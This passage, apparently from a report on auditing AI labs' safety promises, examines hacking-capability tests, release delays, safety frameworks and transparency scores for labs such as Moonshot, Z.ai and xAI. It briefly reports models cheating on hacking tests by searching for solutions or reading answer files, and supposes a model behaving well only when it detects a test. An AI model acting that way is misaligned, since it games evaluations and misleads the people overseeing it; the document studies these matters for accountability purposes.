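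On this reading, the filter's whole effect was to reduce the number of problems solved from 19 to 17. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.66, so if the two builds were equally good at hacking, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about two times in three. With the same percentages, a test of 42 problems would give a p-value of about 0.35, and a test of 63 would give about 0.2, which is still weak evidence.

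Because both builds faced the same problems, a better analysis would compare them problem by problem. Moonshot's totals don't include the results needed for this, but even that comparison couldn't support the claim. In the best case for the filter, the builds would differ on only two problems, both solved by the unfiltered build and failed by the released model, and the p-value would still be 0.5.

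With so few problems, the results fit anything from a drop of about 32 points to a rise of about 13, so they don't show that the filter failed. The comparison with K3 is much firmer. The difference between seven problems and seventeen has a p-value of about 0.004, which is good evidence, even from such a small test, that hacking ability rose between the two releases. But the released model's ranking against DeepSeek's depends on a single problem.

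A larger test could settle whether the filter works. With 210 problems and the same percentages, the intervals would shrink to about 75–86% for the released model and 86–94% for the unfiltered build, and the p-value would fall to about 0.008. This would strengthen the evidence for the filter, but the released model would look just as capable because it would still have solved 81% of the problems.

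A test of that size is feasible. ExploitGym, which several universities built with contributions from researchers at AI companies, has 898 problems based on flaws that developers have since patched, according to Anthropic. A small lab could run a random sample of 200 if the full set cost too much.

Harder problems would help too. GPT-5.6 Sol solved everything in Moonshot's test, so the test can't measure how much stronger it is than the Kimi models. We also can't infer much about the limits of its ability from the perfect score, since the model fully solved only 31.5% of the program files in SRE-Bench, which doesn't provide the source code.

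Moonshot's claim that it removed hacking data gets the verdict "cannot be checked", because the training data is not public. Its claim that the removal reduced the model's ability to hack gets the same verdict, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered build. Outsiders can download the released model from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and run it on a public benchmark next to K3, though a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs a lot of hardware. That would show how well the released model hacks, but not how much the filter changed.

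### What DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai disclose

Moonshot's evidence for its filter is weak, but three other Chinese developers had disclosed much less by 3 June 2026, the cutoff for evidence in the Future of Life Institute's sheets on risk assessment. The sheets cover DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Z.ai's GLM-5. The institute looked for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) and manipulation. It also looked for elicitation methods and for human uplift trials, which measure whether people do better at a harmful task with the model's help.

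For DeepSeek and Alibaba, all of these entries read "Not Mentioned". Elsewhere the index credits Alibaba with disclosing more about misalignment than its peers, but the index's sheet on dangerous-capability tests has nothing for Alibaba under scheming. Z.ai has two partial entries. One records that it released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final round of safety evaluations, but gives no details about those evaluations. The other is a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark on finding flaws in real open-source software.

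The sheets class the CyberGym score as unrelated to risk assessment, which seems a little too strict. Z.ai may have published the score to advertise its model, but outsiders can still learn something from it about how well GLM-5 could help an attacker. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so if Z.ai ran them all, the margin of error is only about 2.5 points either way, far smaller than for any of the Kimi scores. Other people can also rerun the benchmark. But Z.ai didn't connect the score to safety by saying what result would worry the company and what it would do then.

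All three companies got an F for risk assessment. xAI got a slightly better grade, a D-, after publishing only a handful of results, several of them from public benchmarks. It also published comparisons to other models and some tests on versions without safeguards.

Some of the largest labs' tests are about as small as Moonshot's, which seems to have 21 problems. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 34 of the 40 challenges in one public set and on 15 simulated computer networks, and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 35 challenges from another set. But both companies stated these numbers and ran other tests, including the full CyberGym set at Anthropic. A small test is acceptable as one of several if the lab says how small it is.

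A company marked "Not Mentioned" may still have run tests. The index's survey let companies describe unpublished work, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer it. Z.ai did, so its thin entries are harder to explain by a failure to report such work.

Each company's silence should be judged against what it promised. All three signed the Chinese commitments, which don't name dangerous capabilities, so the lack of these tests doesn't break them. Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments, which cover severe risks. If GLM-5 counts as a frontier model, Z.ai has come close to breaking its promise of transparency by publishing almost nothing about how it assessed those risks.

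### Keeping the problems secret

One good reason for a lab not to publish a hacking test is that a published test soon stops working. Once the problems and solutions are online, they can end up in the training data of the next model, which may then recognise an answer instead of working it out. Zhang reports that, to prevent this, SRE-Bench's builders kept all 19 programs private and wrote them from scratch, which took more than 5,000 hours of expert work.

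Models can also look up answers during the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, examined 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Under ordinary conditions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer file. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Forbidding the models to cheat reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

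Secrecy protects Moonshot's xdev-bench-hard less than it protects SRE-Bench, because Moonshot's test uses flaws that are already public. Someone may have posted a working exploit for any of them. If the sealed-off environment that 字母榜 describes blocks the internet, it should stop a model from searching for an exploit during the test, but the model may already have learned one in training. Moonshot could deal with this by reporting when each flaw became public, when its training data ended, and whether anyone read the transcripts to look for cheating.

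The other reason for secrecy is misuse. Publishing recent flaws along with working attacks would help criminals target any machine whose owner has not yet installed the fix. This is a strong reason to withhold the attacks, and perhaps to withhold the list of flaws for a few months.

Neither reason justifies hiding the number of problems. Knowing that there are 21, or the rules for choosing problems and scoring answers, would not help a thief. Zhang publishes the size of SRE-Bench, how its builders made it and the results for five models, but the programs stay private. Any lab could do the same with almost no effort, and readers could then do the statistics without guessing.

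A lab that wants outsiders to believe more than the statistics show can share the test with an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator could rerun it, read the transcripts and check whether the problems are as hard as the lab claims. For K3.1 Pro, an evaluator with access to both builds could also test the filter on problems that Moonshot had never seen. Government testers have already examined the earlier K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a public benchmark of 41 vulnerabilities and gave 95% intervals.

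Labs without an evaluator can run a public benchmark alongside the private one. If the results broadly agree, the private test becomes more credible. If they don't, the lab needs to explain the difference. A lab can also publish a hash of its test, a short code computed from the test files that changes if anyone alters them. Once most users have installed the fixes, the lab can release the test problems, and anyone can use the hash to confirm that they haven't changed since it was published.

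## Checking conditions and delays on a release

An alarming test result protects people only if the lab acts on it. Some labs promise to do so by setting a release condition, a stated result that must hold before they release a model or its weights. Others promise only a delay, after which they will release. The two can look alike in a launch post because labs often run tests during a delay.

An outsider can tell a condition from a delay by asking whether the lab named any finding that would stop the release. For example, a lab might promise to withhold its weights if the model solves more than a fifth of a particular set of hacking tasks. A promise to publish "after testing" is only a delay, because the lab could get a terrible result and still publish.

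The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the largest labs tie capability thresholds to extra safeguards. To make this a release condition, a company also has to say what it will do if the safeguards prove too weak. Otherwise it could build a model that crosses the threshold, add a superficial filter and release the model anyway.

### Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3

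Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls and to give selected security partners access in controlled environments.

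GLM-5.3's scores explain the caution. It got 84.5% on CyberGym, the public benchmark on finding flaws, level with the best American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it got 54.4%, more than double the 24.4% of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were still far ahead on that test, at 78.0% and 76.5%.

The size of the jump seems to have surprised Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws but did not intend so large a gain in exploiting them. If a lab sets a limit before training, it still has a condition in place when the results surprise it. Setting one after seeing the scores is harder, because by then the lab has a finished product and a launch date.

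By the test above, Z.ai promised a delay rather than a condition. In its announcement, which the AI newsletter Interconnects quotes in *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that security partners would evaluate the model first and broader access would follow. It would release the weights "once the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations are complete". The quoted passage doesn't list the evaluations or give a result that would keep the weights private, and Z.ai announced the two-week timetable before the evaluations were finished.

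The partners may not have been the first to get the model, either. On the day of the announcement, Interconnects found it already available through Z.ai's coding plan, a subscription that starts at $18 a month. Unless the partners began work before the launch or received a version with fewer restrictions, paying customers had the model at least as early as the people who were supposed to check it.

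### What Z.ai published afterwards

*GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology firm noze, dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule. If Z.ai had promised to publish within the two weeks, it kept its promise. If it had promised to spend at least the two weeks testing and warning defenders, and noze has the date right, it cut that period short by about a fifth.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, came with the weights and gives more detail about methods than Moonshot's account of its hacking test. It lists the number of tasks in each hacking benchmark, the time limits and the software through which the model worked, and explains how Z.ai restricted internet access to prevent cheating. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks under the longer time limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

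But these scores measure how well the model hacks, and Z.ai had published them with the announcement. The card has no results from the safety evaluations that were the reason for the delay. It doesn't report what the security partners found, how often the model refuses to help with an attack, or how easily someone could retrain it to stop refusing.

It is also unclear what Z.ai strengthened. Interconnects reports that the company screens requests on its own platform and monitors the model's reasoning. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that a lab can't impose either measure on every downloaded copy, and Z.ai conceded this. Most of the hardening for the downloadable version therefore had to be in the model itself, mainly as trained refusals.

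Z.ai could easily have turned this into a condition. In July, CAISI (2026), the British institute's American counterpart, had assessed GLM-5.2 and found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Z.ai could have promised not to publish GLM-5.3's weights until the new model did better on the same kind of test. Both models are available to download, so outsiders can still make the comparison, but too late to affect the release.

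### The licence and the smaller model

The weights came with a new licence. Earlier GLM models used the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The new licence adds a clause for companies that sell access to AI models and, together with their affiliates, have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. As Interconnects quotes it, such a company must pass Z.ai's "security review" before using the model commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers.

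The clause could help because large cloud companies serve many customers, and a review could require them to monitor for misuse. But most criminals fall below the $10 billion revenue threshold, and noze notes that the licence works like the MIT one for everyone below it. The clause also gives Z.ai bargaining power over the biggest companies that might resell its model, so it may have as much to do with business as with security.

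According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights of its smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence while those of the larger model were still due. Flash has about 321 billion parameters, against 753 billion for the full model, and Z.ai confirmed that it was the model listed on the marketplace OpenRouter as Ox Alpha. The article gives no reason for the earlier release; the likeliest is that Z.ai considered Flash less dangerous, but the larger model's card has no hacking scores for Flash that would let a reader check whether it is.

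By 2 September, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model. Z.ai had not promised to delay Flash, so it broke no promise, but its precautions applied only to the full model, the one with fewer downloads.

| Claim about GLM-5.3 | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai publishes the full weights about two weeks after launch | The weights were on Hugging Face by late August | Kept |
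| Security partners evaluate the model before wider access | Subscribers had access on launch day, but partners may have started earlier | Cannot be checked |
| Z.ai completes the necessary safety evaluations before it publishes the weights | The model card has no results from them | Cannot be checked |
| Z.ai strengthens safeguards during the delay | The model card has no before-and-after comparison | Cannot be checked |
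| Very large hosting companies pass a security review | Only Z.ai and the companies would know | Cannot be checked |

A short report from Z.ai could change the second, third and fourth verdicts. It would need to list the evaluations with their dates and results, and quote at least one partner by name.

### Moonshot's rule about the frontier

Moonshot came closer to stating a condition when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This describes a finding that would stop a release, but it is hard to tell what the finding is, because "frontier" could mean the best model of any kind or the best model anyone can download.

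The result depends on whether the comparison includes all models or only open ones. On Moonshot's unpublished hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol did best overall. The best open model, apart from Moonshot's own, was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which Constantin confirms is open.

| Meaning of "frontier" | Score to stay below | Build without the data filter (90.5%) | Released model (81.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of any kind | 100% | Passes | Passes |
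| Best open model | 85.7% | Fails | Passes |

If Moonshot means the best model of any kind, its rule did not require the filter, because the unfiltered build would also have passed. On that reading, no model could have failed, because no model can score above 100%. Moonshot would need a harder test for this version of the rule to have any effect.

If it means the best open model, the rule mattered, because only the unfiltered build would have been more capable than what people can already download. But the test probably had only 21 problems. If so, Kimi's unfiltered build scored one problem higher than DeepSeek's model and the filtered build one problem lower, which is too small a margin to base an irreversible decision on.

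The word "absolute" supports the first reading, and so does Moonshot's defence of the release. According to Maier, the company said that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. This remark covers only one model, but it could be the basis of a decent condition if Moonshot turned it into a general rule and said in advance which test it would use.

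By Moonshot's own figures, the released model satisfies both readings of the rule. The verdict is still "cannot be checked", because the test is private and the company hasn't defined its key term. An outsider could learn more by running K3.1 Pro and its rivals on a public benchmark such as ExploitGym. If K3.1 Pro beat every closed model, it would break the rule on any reading, though Moonshot could reply that it had only stated an aim.

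### A limit that rivals can raise

A deeper weakness of both readings is that other companies set the limit, which can move quickly. In the ExploitBench scores on Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got 24.4%, Kimi K3 got 32.2% in July, and GLM-5.3 got 54.4% in August. If a lab had promised to stay below the best open model, its limit would have more than doubled in one summer even if its policy stayed the same.

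A limit set at the open frontier rises whenever a lab that doesn't observe it releases a more capable open model. Z.ai went well past the previous best open model when it published GLM-5.3. A more careful competitor could then release a model almost as capable and truthfully say that it had not extended the open frontier.

Another problem with using closed models as the limit is that the rule compares what models can do, but the danger also depends on who can use them and with what restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their users, block requests and ban accounts. When one of them releases a stronger model behind those protections, Moonshot's limit goes up, even though Moonshot's model will have none of those protections once people download it.

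There is still a reasonable case for a relative limit. If attackers can already download an equally good model, another one adds little danger, and a lab that holds back alone loses customers without making anyone much safer. This argument is much stronger for the limit based on open models than for the one based on closed models, because an attacker who can't get past OpenAI's safeguards gains something from an open model of similar ability.

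A fixed limit avoids these problems. A lab could promise, for example, not to publish weights for any model that scores above 50% on ExploitBench until outside testers have approved its safeguards. If the lab later decided that the limit was too low, it would have to change it in public and explain why.

Moonshot AI's promise about timing is much easier to judge. Moonshot said in its launch post that it would release the full weights by 4 November. Its model page on Hugging Face was up that day, and on 5 November TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release, so the promise counts as kept. Keeping it is weak evidence about safety, though, because Moonshot had announced the date together with the test results, so the release was already planned.

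### Triggers in the frameworks of Magic, Naver and G42

Safety frameworks suit conditions better than launch posts do, because a lab can write a framework before it knows how its next model will perform. Three small labs that signed the Seoul commitments have each set a trigger, an event or result after which the lab must act.

| Lab | Trigger | What the lab must then do | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
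| Magic | A model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench | Adopt full tests for dangerous capabilities before major further development or public deployment | Probably, but cannot be checked |
| Naver | Three months pass, or performance rises sixfold | Assess its systems again | Yes, many times on the calendar |
| G42 | A model reaches a capability threshold for biological threats or hacking | Apply matching safeguards and security, or restrict deployment or pause development | Cannot be checked |

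Magic builds AI for programming, and its trigger is the most precise of the three. LiveCodeBench is a public set of programming problems, so anyone with access to a Magic model could score it. The 50% threshold now looks low. DeepSeek reported 65.9% for its R1 model in January 2025, and a coding company whose models still scored below 50% almost two years later would struggle to sell them. But under Magic's policy, the company tests its own models after training, and it scored 0% for sharing test results in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues.

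The benchmark's maintainers also keep adding new problems to stop models from relying on memorised answers, so a score of 50% may be easier or harder to reach on one year's problems than on another's. Magic would have to say which version it uses.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't by itself block a release, but Magic would first have to write the tests and safeguards that its policy lacks. The policy requires Magic to halt development if the tests aren't ready. An outsider can therefore look for a new version of the policy that includes these tests and safeguards. If Magic publicly deployed a model that scored above 50% without such a version in place, the verdict would be "broken".

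Naver's three-month schedule is the only one of these triggers that an outsider can confirm without the lab's help, because it depends on the calendar. Naver published its framework in June 2024, so nine quarterly assessments were due by the end of September 2026. The rating for whether Naver carried them out is "cannot be checked" unless it publishes the dates and results. The sixfold rise is much vaguer because performance has no agreed unit. Naver suggests using the amount of computation as an indicator, and outsiders can sometimes estimate that amount from a model's size and training data.

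The schedule requires Naver to test its models, but doesn't require it to hold one back after a particular result. Naver's board or the board's risk committee makes that decision. The board can stop a release, but outsiders can't predict when it would, and they may never learn that it considered doing so.

G42 comes closest to having a full release condition. Its framework links capability thresholds to levels of safeguards and security. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it can't provide the required safeguards, and pause further development if it can't provide the required security.

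The weak point is finding out whether a model has reached a threshold, because G42 defines the thresholds in words and its own staff interpret the tests. G42 also presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model does worse on public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be clearly below it. This is a sensible way for a smaller lab to save money, and outsiders can repeat the comparison for any model they can access. But it works only if the benchmarks measure the dangerous skill, since a model could do worse on general knowledge and still be better at hacking.

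### The case for a short delay

A delay with no condition can still be useful, because defenders can fix flaws before attackers get the tool that finds them. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* (2026) argues that defenders with access to a strong closed model can prepare in the months between its release and the arrival of an open model that matches it.

Z.ai's two-week delay could serve the same purpose on a smaller scale. The company said at launch that its models had helped find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Once GLM-5.3 can be downloaded, anyone can point it at the same projects and may find the same flaws, so each fix that developers make before then is useful.

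It is unclear how many of the flaws developers could fix in time. According to the news digest news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them at launch and was keeping the other 2,383 secret. Some of those may already have had fixes, and Z.ai may have told developers about them weeks earlier. But two weeks is still short compared with the 90 days that Google's Project Zero, a well-known team of security researchers, normally gives developers to fix a flaw before publishing it. Users then need time to install the update.

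Attackers are also getting faster. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reports a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and explains that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. A head start therefore becomes more valuable to defenders who can patch within days, but does little for organisations that take months, as is common with old or specialised systems.

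People disagreed about how much danger to prepare for. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3 and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman had a commercial interest in saying so, because OpenAI competes with Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests the alarm may be exaggerated, because in government tests Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so on about 20 with their safeguards off. But GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than K3 on that benchmark in Z.ai's tests, so K3's failure offers only limited reassurance about GLM-5.3.

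A delay also gives outsiders time to test the model. Kimi K3 launched on 16 July, with its weights due by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI examined it after the launch and found it well behind the strongest closed models at hacking. Defenders could use this finding even though Moonshot had already set the date for releasing the weights.

Interconnects doubts that one company's precautions matter much, since another open model with the same abilities will soon follow. This is a better argument against withholding weights forever than against a short delay to gain time, though it does mean that one lab can't gain much time alone.

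Outsiders should be careful about treating a delay as proof that a lab puts safety first. Delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights may have cost Z.ai nothing, because it was selling subscriptions to the model throughout, and no other company could host the model at a lower price until the weights came out.

Z.ai already keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found, and it could have used this to set a proper condition. For example, it could have promised to publish the weights only when developers had fixed 90% of the serious flaws on the list or a final date had passed, so that one slow project couldn't block the release indefinitely.

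## Checking promises to publish

A promise to publish is the easiest kind to check, because an outsider can see whether the document is online by the due date. The work is mostly clerical, but it has to start before that date.

An outsider should first copy the exact wording of the promise, note where and when the lab published it, and work out the due date. They should then save the page, both on their own disk and with a public service such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. On the due date, they should look for the promised document and save whatever is there. If the document is missing, a dated copy of the page without it is the evidence. After that, they should compare each new version with the last, because labs don't always announce their edits.

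It also helps to decide early what would count as keeping the promise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A lab that promises an "open-source" model and publishes only the weights has arguably delivered less than it promised.

### Who published the framework promised at Seoul

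The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR keeps a list of which companies have published one, and by December 2025 the list accounted for all twenty signatories.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies | Verdict on publishing a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Kept |
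| Related document published | IBM, Samsung | Doubtful |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Broken at the deadline |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not include the framework for severe risks expected under the Seoul text. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Whether that is enough depends on whether Samsung has any frontier model that runs elsewhere.

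The six companies in the last row can still publish a framework late. The table is a year old as of December 2026, so anyone using it should check a company's own site before repeating that the company has no framework.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the same promise much sooner. It announced on 19 February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories had not kept it in full. It named Mistral, xAI and Meta, although METR counts Meta and xAI as having published frameworks. The two results are compatible because METR records whether a company has a framework, while the Midas Project also asked whether the framework contained everything the company had promised.

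### xAI's three-month deadline

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, was still a new lab when the Seoul deadline arrived. xAI (2025) met it with a draft dated 10 February, and wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months". That made the update due on 10 May.

Ten days later xAI had a second copy of the draft online, dated 20 February 2025. It contained the same sentence, so a reader who found only this copy would have put the due date at 20 May. The first copy let xAI's model Grok answer dangerous requests only from vetted, highly trusted users. The second added an exception for information that was already easy to find, for instance by an internet search. xAI still called the document its "first draft iteration" and included no list of changes.

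Both dates passed without a new version. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that xAI had missed the 10 May deadline, which the Midas Project had spotted. In July xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI's finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after the earlier due date and 92 days after the later one.

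xAI therefore kept its promise to publish an update but broke the deadline, whichever copy one uses. It could object that it had only said it "planned" to publish within three months. That is a fair point about the wording, but a company that changes such a plan can easily say so.

Press accounts are a poor substitute for the original documents here. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, says xAI released the draft at the Seoul summit, but that summit took place nine months before the draft came out. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the August framework as six months late. That is right if the deadline was the Paris summit and the draft doesn't count as a framework, but xAI's own deadline was in May.

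### Comparing one version with the next

A lab can also change its framework after publishing it. A Future of Life Institute report found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). METR keeps old versions of frameworks, which makes such changes easier to follow. Its *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from February 2026 or later.

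xAI's framework shows how much a reader can miss by looking only at the current version.

| Date of version | Numerical limits |
|---|---|
| 10 and 20 February 2025 (drafts) | "X%", with examples such as 30% on the hacking benchmark Cybench |
| 20 August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry; dishonest less than half the time on MASK |
| 30 December 2025 | The same two limits |
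| 30 June 2026 | None |

MASK is a public benchmark that measures whether a model lies under pressure. In the December version, xAI kept both limits but rewrote the framework to comply with a new California law and adopted that law's definition of a catastrophe. This made the framework somewhat stricter, because xAI's earlier definition started at more than a hundred deaths, while the law's starts at death or serious injury to more than fifty people. Both definitions also count damage of over $1 billion.

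In the June 2026 version, xAI removed both limits and the section on public transparency, which had listed benchmark results among the things the company might share after major releases (xAI, 2026). But some of the new wording is firmer. xAI now commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable". It gives no number for "acceptable", so outsiders no longer have a limit to compare a published score against.

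Some edits are so small that only a saved copy would reveal them. xAI's first model card, for Grok 4, originally described tests by the UK AI Security Institute. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI removed every mention of the institute on 21 or 22 August 2025 without announcing the change, and left the card's "last updated" date at 20 August. The deleted passage included the finding that Grok 4 without safeguards might plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. The card still cited "third-party testing" as evidence that the model was worse at hacking than a human professional, but readers could no longer tell who had done the testing.

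There may be an innocent explanation, such as a request from the institute. But a reader who relied on the date on the card would have had no reason to look for a change.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Few labs promise to publish more than a framework, a model card or a set of weights. Outsiders can get a wider view of what a lab discloses from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have run since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, published in December 2025.

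The index has 100 indicators. Thirty-four concern what went into a model, such as data and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including tests for risks, and thirty-six concern how people use it and how the company responds to misuse. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own transparency reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information.

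The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

| Company | Score | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | Low 70s | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (average) | Just under 40 | The companies, except for Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | 32 | The researchers |
| Alibaba | 26 | The researchers |
| Mistral | High teens | The researchers |
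| xAI and Midjourney | 14 each | The researchers |

The figures for Writer, Mistral and the five large American companies follow from the group averages that Wan and colleagues give.

Two small labs, Writer and AI21 Labs, did far better than OpenAI, Google and the other giants. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, had scored only 25 in 2023. A small staff evidently doesn't prevent a lab from disclosing a lot, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. Both labs, like IBM and Amazon, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for more paperwork than consumers do.

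Publishing weights seems to matter less than one might expect. Companies with open models scored higher on average, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of the difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30.

Companies' scores differ partly because some companies wrote their own reports and the researchers wrote the rest. A company can disclose facts that nobody had published, while the researchers can only use what they find. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. The researchers also made several indicators harder between the two editions, so the fall doesn't mean that Mistral withdrew 37 pieces of information. Some companies did stop disclosing information, including AI21 Labs, which reported the computation and energy used for its model in 2024 but no longer did so a year later.

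The scores are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models the scores are based on, including DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Grok 3. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI have all released newer models since.

The index measures how much a company discloses, whether or not it promised to, so a good score doesn't show that the company has kept any particular promise. IBM has the highest score in the index's history, yet it is one of the two Seoul signatories that published something other than the framework they had promised.

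Moonshot, Z.ai, Naver, G42, Cohere and Magic are not among the thirteen companies, but anyone can put the same questions to them. The most useful questions for judging safety pledges are whether the lab discloses its risk thresholds, who outside the company tested the model before release, and whether the safeguards worked. Another is how much the test questions overlap with the training data, which none of the thirteen adequately disclosed.

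### Reading a lab's documents against each other

Once a lab has published several documents, an outsider can compare them without its help. Suppose a lab's launch post lists a new model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 8%, while the developer guide lists it as 6%. The two figures come from different test sets, and neither document includes the other figure.

Both figures could be correct, because a model will make more things up on harder questions. The second is a quarter lower than the first, though, so a developer who read only the guide would think better of the model. A reader couldn't tell which figure was closer to what users will experience without knowing what was in each test. It would be sensible to quote both figures, name the document each came from, and ask the lab to explain the difference. It would be unfair to accuse this lab of hiding the higher figure,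 because it put that figure in the more prominent place.

The comparison matters more when one document sets a limit and another gives the result. A week after xAI published a 50% limit on dishonesty, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, as Gallagher reports. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding, but the sentence that set the limit made no such exception. The verdict on the pledge is "broken", and both the limit and the result came from xAI. A reader who started with the June 2026 framework would find no limit and wouldn't learn that xAI had exceeded one.

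AI Lab Watch made a similar comparison with the February draft and found that Grok 4's hacking scores were well above the draft's example limits. xAI broke no promise, since it had offered those limits only as examples. It is also unclear whether they were meant for a model with or without its safeguards. Still, xAI didn't explain why the finished framework had no limit on hacking scores.

### When the document is empty

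A lab can publish on time and still tell its readers very little. xAI's draft of February 2025 was online for the Paris summit, but it applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it covered nothing that xAI was then offering or building. It also had a placeholder instead of a limit for every benchmark. An outsider who checked only whether a document existed would have marked the promise as kept.

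xAI's finished framework included specific numbers, but they may not measure much. AI Lab Watch objects that MASK tests whether a model will lie when told to support a particular conclusion, which has little to do with whether it would secretly pursue goals of its own. A model could pass by behaving well only when it detected signs of a test. xAI also asserted that its security could stop a motivated thief who lacked government backing, but gave no evidence that outsiders could examine.

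Stelling and colleagues found the published frameworks so vague that it is often hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

An outsider can guard against an empty document by writing down, before the due date, what it must contain. The Seoul commitments already provide this list for the framework they require: thresholds for severe risks, the measures that will keep a model below them, and what the company will do if those measures fail. xAI's February draft would have failed this check on the thresholds alone. Even a complete document would not show whether the lab follows it.

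## Getting evidence from outside evaluators

A lab writes its own frameworks, model cards and launch posts. A careful reader of these documents can notice a missed deadline or a contradiction, but can't tell whether the lab's models behave as it says. Checking that requires someone outside the lab to test the models, and how much the tests can establish depends largely on the access the lab gives the evaluator.

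### Levels of access

Evaluators have black-box access if they can only send a model requests and read its replies. With white-box access, they can also inspect and alter the model's internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a third category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers the material around a model, such as training data, logs and company documents. It also notes that developers decide how much access to give and often allow only black-box access.

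For judging a small lab's pledges, five levels are worth telling apart.

| Access | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | How the product behaves today, with the lab's filters on | What the model could do without the filters |
| Downloaded weights | What anyone can do with the model, including after further training | How the lab trained and tested it |
| The model before release | Problems that the lab can still fix | Whether the lab then releases the same version |
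| A version without safeguards | How capable the model is at dangerous tasks | How well the safeguards protect the public |
| Staff-like access to records | Whether the lab ran the tests it promised, and how it responded to the results | Anything the lab didn't write down or kept back |

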